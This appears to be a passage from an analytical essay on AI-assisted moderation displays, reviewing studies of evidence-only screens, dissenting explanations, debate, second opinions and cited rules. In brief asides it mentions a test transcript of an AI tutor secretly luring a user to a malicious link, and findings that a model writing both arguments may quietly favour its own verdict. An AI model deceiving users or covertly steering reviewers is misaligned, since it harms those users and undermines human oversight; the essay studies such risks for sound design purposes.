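A system like this needs a way to calculate which answer a fact supports and how strongly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called the weight of evidence. For a possible answer h and a feature x of the case, it is

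weight of evidence = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]

A positive weight supports an answer, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose captions that condemn violence appear on 40% of the graphic posts that should stay up and 10% of those that should be removed. The ratio is 4, so the caption's weight for "leave up" is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Because there are only two possible answers, its weight for "remove" is −1.39. If posts that should stay up are also 1.2 times as likely as the others to come from accounts with no past violations, a clean record has a weight of 0.18 for "leave up".

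If the two features are independent within each group of posts, their weights can be added. The total is 1.57, which corresponds to multiplying the ratios (4 × 1.2 = 4.8). If "remove" and "leave up" were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 4.8 to 1 in favour of "leave up", a probability of 83%.

A reviewer can add up the weights to get the AI's verdict and something close to its confidence score, so a display of weighted evidence hides the verdict only if she doesn't do so. The advantage of the display is that she can disregard a feature she considers irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees that dense hair in a photograph has influenced a skin cancer diagnosis and decides to ignore the hair.

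### Tests of evaluative AI

In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether the sale price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The experimenters picked houses so that the AI was right about half of them. One group saw the AI's answer and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price categories, also without the AI's answer.

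| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong AI | Disagreed with a right AI | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| That evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

Compared with showing people the recommendation, showing them evidence on all three prices reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points, but increased disagreement with right ones by about 7 points. People who saw the evidence also gave slightly better probability estimates and took no longer.

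The middle row shows a risk of simply deleting the verdict from an existing explanation. People in that group saw evidence for an answer without being told which answer it supported. A smaller set of participants explained their choices in writing, and those who saw this display often ignored the evidence and relied on the facts about the house.

The experiment had no group without AI help, so it can't show how much any of the displays influenced people. With three possible prices, someone who ignored the AI would sometimes have made the same mistake. The 53.3% therefore includes some wrong answers that the evidence didn't cause.

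Miller was also one of the experimenters, and an independent test was less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions. The system showed evidence for and against each option only when people asked for it, and they made little use of it.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises two other comparisons. Ma and colleagues compared a balanced analysis of each possible answer with a direct recommendation in a simple text-classification task, and found that each had its advantages. In an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, pilots received a recommended airport, continuous information about the constraints at nearby airports, or both. They accepted the information more readily than the recommendation, and were less likely to rely too much on the AI. They decided faster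 when they had both.

Reicherts and colleagues tried another way to help without giving an answer. Their 21 participants managed an imaginary investment portfolio. In one version, they wrote down their reasons for a decision and the AI commented on them. In the other, the AI recommended investments. Comments led to slightly better portfolios, while recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred. Writing down reasons takes a reviewer time on every case, so this approach may suit appeals better than a fast queue.

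### Decisions under time pressure

Many reviewers have little time to examine evidence, and emergency room doctors have even less. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers, mostly doctors, to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recorded voice described each child's condition for about a minute and a half, and participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

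They handled some cases without AI help. In others, a screen collected the vital signs and examination findings as the voice reported them. In the rest, the screen also gave a recommendation after the report ended. The experimenters wrote the recommendations themselves and made a quarter of them wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 80% higher with information and a recommendation than without help (interval 21% to 170%). They were 26% higher with information alone, but that interval runs from a 21% decrease to a 98% increase. The two kinds of help did not differ significantly, and neither slowed people down.

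The recommendation may not account for all of the larger gain. Final answers that participants chose while the voice was still speaking, before any recommendation had appeared, were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% with information alone, although both screens had shown the same kind of information up to then. The early answers exclude those that participants corrected after the recommendation appeared, which explains part of the gap, but there were only 16 such corrections in 408 decisions. Chance probably accounts for some of the rest.

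The study doesn't support the idea that, in an emergency, information alone is better than information with a recommendation. It doesn't show that adding a recommendation is better either, because the difference could be due to chance.

### The model's two leading answers

A display can also narrow the reviewer's options without recommending one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers according to a language model, GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each. The questions included reading comprehension, logic puzzles, advanced science, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The main results come from 122 questions on which the model had low confidence.

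| | Unaided | With two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The gain was significant when the model's main answer was right but not when it was wrong. With help, people were about as accurate as the model alone, which scored 37.7%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues describe this pattern as overreliance. Evidence had a similar effect in the DeepMind study, with a clear gain when the AI was right and no significant change when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues called that pattern the ideal, although Rishub Jain led both projects.

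How people used the suggestions is better evidence of overreliance. When the model was wrong, they adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and were right in only 22.0% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions. But unaided people got about four in five of these questions wrong, so many who adopted a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway, and accuracy had little room to fall. In the DeepMind study, unaided raters were right on 61.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong, so showing evidence could have lowered accuracy much more there.

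The suggestions misled people on some questions. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them answered incorrectly, while most of the unaided group answered correctly. Many of these questions were tedious, and people seem to have used a suggestion as a shortcut. On 18 others, most people who saw the suggestions were right even though both were wrong. The suggestions helped most with long texts, where people could learn from them what to look for and then easily check the passage.

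When people passed over a correct suggestion on the logic and science questions, it was often the second of the two. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the first answer they see. Participants may also have reasonably assumed that the model listed its preferred answer first. Either way, showing two answers without recommending one can still lead people to favour the first.

The participants were not experts in the subjects, and only 46 people saw the two-answer display. Specialists might gain less from the suggestions or be better at rejecting the wrong ones.

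### Who chooses the evidence

An evidence-only display leaves the conclusion to the reviewer, but someone or something still chooses which evidence she sees. Suppose ten facts bear on the witness's post, and each doubles the odds of the answer it supports. Six support "remove" and four support "leave up". If the two answers were equally likely at first, the ten facts together make the odds 4 to 1 for removal. If the AI shows only three of the facts that support "leave up", the odds appear to be 8 to 1 for leaving the post up. The reviewer would then favour the less likely answer, even though every fact she saw was true and she reasoned correctly from them.

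The evidence in the DeepMind study was also selected according to the AI's verdict. The assistant searched each sentence many times, and raters saw material only from a run that had reached the majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, the quotations came from a run that had reached the wrong answer. Raters' accuracy did not fall, perhaps because they could see the AI's other search results and search for themselves. No group saw the quotations without the search results, so the study can't show how much those results protected raters.

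Evidence can also mislead people when it isn't shown selectively. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, the correct price for one house was high, but everything on the screen supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who explained their choice for this house chose medium.

When an AI breaks a case into smaller questions, it can leave out the one that matters. In another part of their study, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each problem into smaller questions, answer those it was sure of, ask people about the rest and combine all the answers. One transcript showed an AI tutor secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions on topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The procedure got every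 low-confidence deception transcript wrong, though there were only a few. The participants were not solely responsible for these errors, because the model wrote the final answers.

Reviewers are better protected when they have their own view of the case. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following the development of an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video. The clinicians examined each child and decided on treatment before they saw the estimate. They came to trust the system when they could compare its estimates with their own assessments, and a simple graph helped them more than explanations of how the model worked. The study involved only three clinicians and nine infants, and it concerned trust rather than accuracy. But a moderator who sees only extracts from a post can't make that comparison, so the full image and caption should stay on the screen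 whatever extracts the AI selects.

The platform can also let reviewers run their own searches and show them what the AI searched for. Requiring equal amounts of evidence on each side would not solve the problem, because showing three facts for and three against would make the six-to-four case look evenly balanced.

### The cost of withholding the verdict

Evidence takes time to read. Every form of help in the DeepMind study slowed raters down. Search results on their own slowed them most, but raters also took much longer with displays that included evidence than they did unaided. The house-price experiment found no slowdown, but its evidence was only a few weights for each price, which people could read at a glance. Sporsem and colleagues note that evaluative AI takes more mental effort to use than a recommendation and is poorly suited to quick, low-stakes decisions. Most decisions in a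 moderation queue are probably quick and low-stakes, though the decision about the witness's post is not.

Hiding a verdict that is usually right also lowers accuracy. In the DeepMind study, when the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and judgments were 6.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only evidence. When it was wrong, they were about 19 points less accurate. The two displays would do equally well if the AI were right about 74% of the time, by the same calculation as for the written explanations of skin lesions. Raters would do better with the AI's reasoning and judgments above that rate, and with evidence alone below it. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 hard sentences.

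The house-price results give a similar break-even accuracy. Replacing the recommendation with evidence on all three prices reduced agreement with the AI by about 20.6 percentage points when it was wrong and 6.6 points when it was right, so the benefit and harm balance when the AI is right about 76% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because people who avoided the AI's wrong price may have picked another wrong one. Both estimates assume that people would respond the same way to a more accurate AI, and the DeepMind figure applies to raters with little practice.

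In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation showed no significant change in their decision threshold. A platform that is much more concerned about wrongful removals than about posts wrongly left up might accept slightly lower accuracy to avoid a shift in that threshold.

Hiding the verdict makes the most sense when the AI passes only the hard posts to the reviewer. If the law requires a person to decide every case, she also reviews the many easy posts, and seeing the verdict would help her with those. The platform could show the verdict only when the AI's accuracy on similar posts is high, but reviewers would soon learn that a missing verdict means the AI is less accurate on that kind of post.

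## Showing the argument for each side

When a screen shows only evidence, the reviewer has to work out what each item means for her decision. A platform could instead show her an argument for each answer. For the witness's post, one panel would give the argument for leaving the image up, which is that the poster is documenting the attack and condemns it in the caption. Another would give the argument for removing it, which is that the injuries are severe and people could come across them without warning. Because the reviewer sees arguments for both answers, she has no single AI answer to accept.

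The opposing argument can come from another model that disagrees or from a model instructed to argue the other side. The reviewer can learn something about how hard the case is only when the models actually disagree.

### When a second model disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) gave this kind of display a formal definition. Let f and g be two models trained for the same task, let x be a case, and let e(x, f) be an explanation of the answer that f gives to x. Then

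e(x, g) is a dissenting explanation for e(x, f) if f(x) ≠ g(x)

If f answers "leave up" and g answers "remove", the reasons for g's answer are a dissenting explanation for the reasons behind f's.

They tested the idea with 178 online participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. The main model was usually right about 87% of such reviews, but the experimenters picked 20 on which another model disagreed with it, and it was wrong on eight of them. Everyone saw its predictions for the same 20 reviews, in one of four forms:

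- the prediction alone
- the prediction, with highlights on the words that supported it
- the same highlights, followed by the other model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- the prediction, with highlights on the words for and against it, all taken from the main model

People who saw the dissenting explanation accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw only the supporting words. They also accepted fewer than people who saw one model's evidence for and against. Accuracy over all 20 reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

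Supporting highlights did not make people accept more wrong predictions than they did with no explanation, though Reingold and colleagues had also expected this effect. Highlighted words may be less persuasive than the fluent written explanations that did extra harm in the skin-lesion study.

They take the stable accuracy as a sign that dissent did more than make people reject the model's predictions in general. I don't think it shows this. If people accepted fewer of the eight wrong predictions and their accuracy stayed exactly the same, they must also have rejected more of the twelve right ones. Suppose dissent lowered agreement by 15 percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike. People would gain 1.2 correct answers and lose 1.8, so their accuracy would fall by 3 points, a drop that could easily go undetected with groups of about 45 people.

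The experiment also doesn't show whether the dissenting argument mattered or only the news that another model disagreed, because no group saw the opposite prediction without its explanation. The news alone can be valuable. Suppose one model is right on 80% of posts and another on 75%, and their errors are independent:

first right, second wrong: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

second right, first wrong: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

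The models disagree on 35 of every 100 posts, and the more accurate model is right on 20 of those 35 (57%). They agree on the other 65 and are right on 92% of them. A reviewer who learns that the models disagree should therefore trust the more accurate model much less than its overall accuracy suggests, even before reading either argument.

The reviewer loses this information if the platform manufactures the disagreement. Reingold and colleagues describe ways to do so, such as retraining a model on a single case until its answer flips, which worked for roughly 80% of their test cases. If every post comes with a dissent, the reviewer can no longer use dissents to identify the hard posts, and the main model's chance of being right stays at 80%.

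### One model arguing both sides

A language model can write an argument for either answer on request. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* to help 80 online workers check claims that other people had written to mislead. One group saw ChatGPT's answer with an explanation, and another saw its arguments for and against each claim side by side. The model was the older GPT-3.5, and its single explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims.

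| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Showing both arguments removed the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit from right ones. By the same calculation as in earlier sections, this would do as well as showing a single explanation if ChatGPT were right 60% of the time. It was right more often, so the single explanation did better overall. Showing both arguments was also no better than showing the Wikipedia passages, although the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim to read, compared with one minute for a single explanation. Each group had only 16 people, so all these figures are rough.

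Some of the false arguments were easy to spot. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it. ChatGPT's argument against it was that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim, even though 14 is more than 13. An argument for the wrong side can thus help a careful reader when its flaw is obvious, but newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

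A small medical study suggests that expertise helps people use opposing explanations. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. They answered alone, then again after seeing heat maps for the opposing diagnoses, without a recommendation. Experienced clinicians became more accurate on complex cases, while less experienced ones benefited less, perhaps because comparing two maps was too difficult for them. The study compared these second answers with the clinicians' own first answers, so a second look at the X-rays may explain part of the gain.

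### Debate and consultancy

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of one AI model has this structure. It also cites an experiment with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent would have had a reason to bring that evidence up.

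*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, an older model, and judged the claim again. The AI had access to reference sources, and participants could ask it questions.

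Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancies. The advantage of debate was large among people with mainstream views, who were 71.1% accurate after debates and 55.9% accurate after consultancies. Among sceptics the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People were also better at judging their own reliability after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier score, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual correctness (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone with no information who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancies.

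However, the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results, when combined, show that people finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that is right 80% of the time, people would be right about 75% of the time. On a queue of hard posts where the AI is right 60% of the time, they would be right 65% of the time. These estimates assume that people would respond to a more accurate consultant in the same way.

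The design in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem. The consultant does not have to defend answers it would otherwise reject, and the critic acts more as a checker of the answer than as an advocate for the opposite one. The paper is about training models, but a moderation screen could use the same idea. A critic could point out that the witness's caption is ambiguous without claiming that the image must come down.

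The consultant also influenced people much more than AI advice did in other studies. When people started with a wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, they switched in 75% of sessions. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it in only 49%. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the corresponding figures were 34% and 80%. The tasks differ, but a long exchange with an AI that answers questions may well persuade people more than just seeing an AI's verdict.

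### Human and model judges

A larger study from October 2026 also favours debate, though less clearly than it appears from its headline figures. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant judged only one case, and about half started with a false general belief about its topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued each side in three turns of up to 100 words.

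| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, in groups that later discussed the case | 52.0% | 63.0% |

Only the gain in the top row was statistically significant. But that group began below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who randomly change answers they are unsure of will drift towards 50%, so some of the 16-point gain could have happened without the debate. The group, about 90 people judging by the percentages, was also too small to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The bottom row is also useful evidence, because those participants began near 50% and still improved by 11 points, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

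Participants who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Among those who judged debates alone or before a discussion, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for those who were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% were that confident, so a platform that accepted only their decisions would have to send the other 72.4% to a colleague.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models started with high accuracy and had little room to improve. Still, a platform can't test a two-sided display on a model and assume that people will react the same way.

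Whether debate would help a moderator also depends on what she can already see. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments notes that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such a difference in information, debate did not consistently do better than having judges answer the question directly. A moderator has the image, the caption and the rule in front of her, so two systems arguing over them may add little unless they bring in facts she would not have found, such as a report confirming the attack.

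### Second opinions and panels of advisers

A second opinion is a simpler way to show disagreement. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed people 20 film reviews with an AI's predictions, 15 of which were correct, and asked them to decide whether each review was positive or negative. Some of the 428 participants in the first experiment also saw another person's answer to every review, without reasons.

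Second opinions lowered overreliance, raised underreliance and left accuracy about the same. A further experiment with 516 people found much the same effects whether the second opinion was labeled as coming from a person or another AI. Answers without explanations had a similar effect, which supports the suspicion that a dissenting explanation works partly by alerting people to a disagreement.

People did not seem to take into account how accurate the second opinion was. Overreliance fell most when the other person agreed with the AI on only about 30% of reviews, or six out of 20. The AI was wrong on only five reviews, so the other person could have been right on at most five of the 14 where they disagreed, plus the six where they agreed. Their accuracy was therefore at most 55%, well below the AI's 75%. Participants had no direct information about the other person's accuracy, and a moderator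 who sees a dissent from an unfamiliar model would be in the same position.

When several advisers agree, the reviewer can feel pressure to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time. The tasks were to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Three advisers led to more accurate decisions than one on the income and dating tasks, and five brought no further gain.

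With three advisers, people responded very differently to a unanimous panel and a panel with one dissenter:

| Task | Switched to a right panel: unanimous / one dissenter | Kept a right answer against a wrong panel: unanimous / one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

When one panel member dissented, people were far more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to accept a correction. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as overreliance, and some participants did say they felt they had to go along with the majority. But following a unanimous panel can also be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70%. Conforming also did not make people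 less accurate overall. When they had first disagreed with the panel, they ended up right in 53% to 57% of cases if it was unanimous and 47% to 51% if it was split.

If the models make the same errors, a unanimous answer would be less reliable than that. All the models in this experiment learned from the same 500 cases, and a platform's models may also have learned from the same past moderation decisions.

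Advice from a panel of five AI models improved people's accuracy when the models split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, though cases that divide the models almost evenly may also just be harder.

People can also put pressure on each other. In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When the researchers instead grouped individual answers and took the majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Conformity was clear among AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, 54% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority.

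### Equal space and unequal strength

Reviewers may infer from two panels of the same size that the arguments in them are equally good. Suppose the AI is right about 95% of posts of a certain kind, and the screen shows a 100-word argument for each answer. A reviewer who concludes that the question is open will rely on her own judgment. If she is right about 70% of such posts alone, the display could lead her to make up to 25 fewer correct decisions per hundred posts. None of these experiments varied how much space each side received, so how often people make this mistake is unknown.

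*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), a research agenda, argues that people need to know whether an argument rests on strong evidence or speculation, and when models disagree. Labelling the strength of each argument would reduce false balance, but it would also show the reviewer which answer the system favours. Like a confidence score, the labels would then mislead her if they didn't track whether that answer is right.

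A platform could also show the opposing argument only when a separately trained model disagrees with the first. In the earlier example, the models disagree on 35 posts in a hundred, and the better model is right on only 57% of those. Two arguments of similar length would then give a roughly fair impression of the odds. The platform could add that, when these models disagree, the one recommending "leave up" has been right 57% of the time. However, the reviewer gets no warning about the five posts in a hundred on which both models make the same mistake, and she may examine those less carefully because she sees no opposing argument.

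### When the better argument is for the wrong answer

Showing both arguments helps only if the right answer tends to come with the more convincing one. But people may respond to features that have little to do with an argument's quality. In the hotel-review experiment, a few participants said they had followed whichever prediction had more highlighted words.

An AI's persuasiveness may also depend on which answer the model would give if asked directly. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested this with four models on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The team counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently, including when they reworded the question. The models then debated each other, with a fifth model as judge.

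All four models won more often when they argued for their own answers. If the same is true on moderation questions, a model that writes both panels may make a weaker case for the answer it didn't choose. The reviewer would then lean towards the model's verdict without seeing it.

Another possible explanation is that the judge and the debating models share many beliefs because they were trained in similar ways. The judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing, so it may have favoured answers it already agreed with. The study included no human judges. Its questions also had no known right answers, so it can't show whether the more persuasive side was correct.

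In a separate comparison of the same models' arguments, GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which answer the model believed. It rated arguments that contradicted the model's belief as clearer and more relevant than those that supported it. The arguments that look better individually may therefore not be the ones that win a debate, and a platform that checks only the quality of its two panels could miss a difference in how persuasive they are.

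The order of the arguments also affected the judge's decisions. When the debaters took turns and the second could reply to the first, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. Having both write at the same time removes the advantage of replying, but one argument still has to appear first or on the left.

There may be no agreed right decision about the witness's post, and without one we can't test whether the arguments persuade reviewers to decide correctly. Also, only the argument for removing the image can be supported by quoting a written rule.

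### Whether reviewers read both arguments

Reviewers may also ignore both arguments. In the Google DeepMind study, people who saw two opposing outputs did no better than people without help, perhaps because they had so much to read. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each, and even the shorter debates on scientific topics ran up to 600 words. A moderator with a long queue can't spend that much time on every post.

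Making the second opinion optional would reduce how much reviewers have to read. In a third experiment by Lu and colleagues, some of the 336 participants could ask for another person's answer. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI's wrong predictions than similar people who had no second opinions, and they did not reject more of its right ones. This held only when the other person usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may also differ from those who don't in ways the comparison didn't account for. A reviewer who is confidently wrong about the witness's post is unlikely to ask, so the platform may need to show her the opposing argument whether she wants it or not.

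## Showing a cited rule against a learned judgment

A platform can give two opposing arguments equal space on the screen. Equal treatment is harder when one side is a written rule and the other is a model's score. Suppose the platform's rule reads, "Remove any post that displays severe injuries from real violence." One part of the system matches the witness's post to this rule and cites it. Another part, the classifier that learned from past moderation decisions, gives "leave up" a score of 84%. They offer the reviewer very different things:

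| | Cited rule | Learned judgment |
|---|---|---|
| What she can read | The rule's wording and purpose | A score and some similar past posts |
| Who is behind it | A policy team that can explain or change it | Many earlier reviewers, who may have left no reasons |
| Why she might follow it | Her employer told her to | Earlier reviewers usually decided this way |
| How it can mislead her | Its authors did not foresee the case | Earlier reviewers were careless or worked under another rule |

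Reviewers probably feel safer removing a post simply because they can point to the rule if someone complains, whereas they would have only a number to justify leaving it up.

The policy team wrote the cited rule, but a model concluded that it covers this post. The reviewer is therefore comparing the conclusions of two models, one of which comes with the platform's official wording. The model that applies the rule is often a language model with the policy text in its instructions, an arrangement known as policy-as-prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that this is inadequate on its own, because moderation depends on context, time and intention.

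### Why a citation persuades

A citation implies that the rule exists and applies to the case. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that the rule exists, but to confirm that it applies, she has to examine the post and work out what each term of the rule means. If she confirms only that the rule exists, she may still feel that she has checked the citation. This is an inference, but experiments on citations and on legal provisions give it some support.

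Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some answers came with one or five links, and for some participants the experimenters had picked these links at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

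Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Holding the mouse over a citation, which displayed the link's address, counted as checking it, so these participants may not have read the source. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). Checking may have showed participants that the links were useless, though people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it. The experiment measured trust but did not measure decisions.

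A wrong rule is harder to spot than a random link, because it usually comes from the right policy and concerns a similar subject. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such errors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report has to give reasons. The study's 450 participants, all living in Germany, looked through 12 invented posts. Two of the posts were illegal, and participants chose the provision of German criminal law that each one broke.

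One group worked without AI. A second saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted, as in Miller's evaluative AI. For both groups with AI, the experimenters made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The table gives the share of people who chose the correct provision:

| | One provision highlighted | Arguments on several provisions |
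|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The difference in the top row could be due to chance, but the one in the bottom row is too large for that. Accuracy fell most when the AI favoured a near miss, such as the ban on inciting crime for a post that incited hatred. It fell less when the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, and least when the provision had nothing to do with the post, such as the one on forging data. We would expect this if people check whether a citation is on the right subject more carefully than whether its conditions are met.

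Arguments on several provisions helped most with near misses, where they multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 11 (interval 4 to 28), even though the experimenters had given the wrong provision stronger arguments than its rivals. However, the two displays also differed in that only one highlighted an answer, and the highlight alone may have caused some of the harm.

These participants were members of the public who rarely read criminal law. Professional moderators know their policy well and may be less swayed by a quotation from it. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) studied 25 moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 800 posts on each of three screens. One screen showed only the post. Another added the paragraph of the policy that the post supposedly violated. The third marked the relevant words in the post and labelled them, for instance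 as the "target" or a "dehumanising comparison".

The policy paragraph had no measurable effect on speed, while the labelled words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the policy paragraph only when in doubt, and another 12% said they had ignored it. 60% said they had used the labelled words consistently.

Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on the 10% of posts that broke no rule. Each screen produced about 2,000 judgments of such posts. If those judgments were independent, a change of more than about three percentage points would probably have been significant. Quoting a rule therefore doesn't seem to have led these moderators to remove many posts wrongly. However, the explanations came from people rather than a model, and all of them pointed to a violation, so no moderator had to choose between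 a rule and a reason to leave the post up.

### Words that settle the case early

The words around a citation can give away an answer before the reviewer has considered the case:

| Wording | What it takes for granted | A more open wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Violation" | The rule applies | "This rule may apply" |
| "Exception" | The rule applies, and leaving the post up needs a special reason | "Does the rule cover this post?" |
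| "Override" | The decision is already "remove", and she would be going against it | Two equal buttons, "Remove" and "Leave up" |
| "Likely false positive" | The rule does not apply | "The classifier reached a different conclusion" |

A limited search found no experiment on how such words affect reviewers, so their effect is an inference. If they have an effect, it is most likely by changing the decision threshold. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that the post should stay up. If asked whether to remove it or leave it up, she leaves it up. If asked whether it qualifies for an exception, she may feel that she needs to be 80% sure and so remove it, even though her view of the post is the same.

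Some of these words accurately describe some policies. If a policy has a written exception for news reporting and requires clear evidence before a reviewer applies it, "exception" correctly conveys the burden of proof. The word causes trouble when a designer's choice to use it creates a burden that the policy team never intended.

### Three kinds of conflict

The classifier's 84% doesn't show why earlier reviewers left similar posts up. The injuries in those posts may have been milder. The reviewers may have thought that "displays" doesn't cover people who document an attack. Or they may have thought that the rule did cover the posts but that enforcing it would be wrong. All three would produce the same score, but each is a different disagreement with the rule and needs its own question:

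| What is in dispute | Question for the reviewer | What would help her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the facts meet the rule's conditions | Are the injuries real and severe? | The full image, a news report of the attack |
| What the rule means | Does "displays" cover a post that documents an attack? | The rule's purpose, its definitions, earlier rulings |
| Whether the rule may yield | If the rule covers this post, should it still stay up? | The harm from each mistake, and a statement of what she is allowed to do |

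This division is a proposal rather than an experimental finding. It is meant to stop reviewers from settling one dispute with evidence about another. For example, a news report can prove that the injuries are real, but it doesn't show what the word "displays" means.

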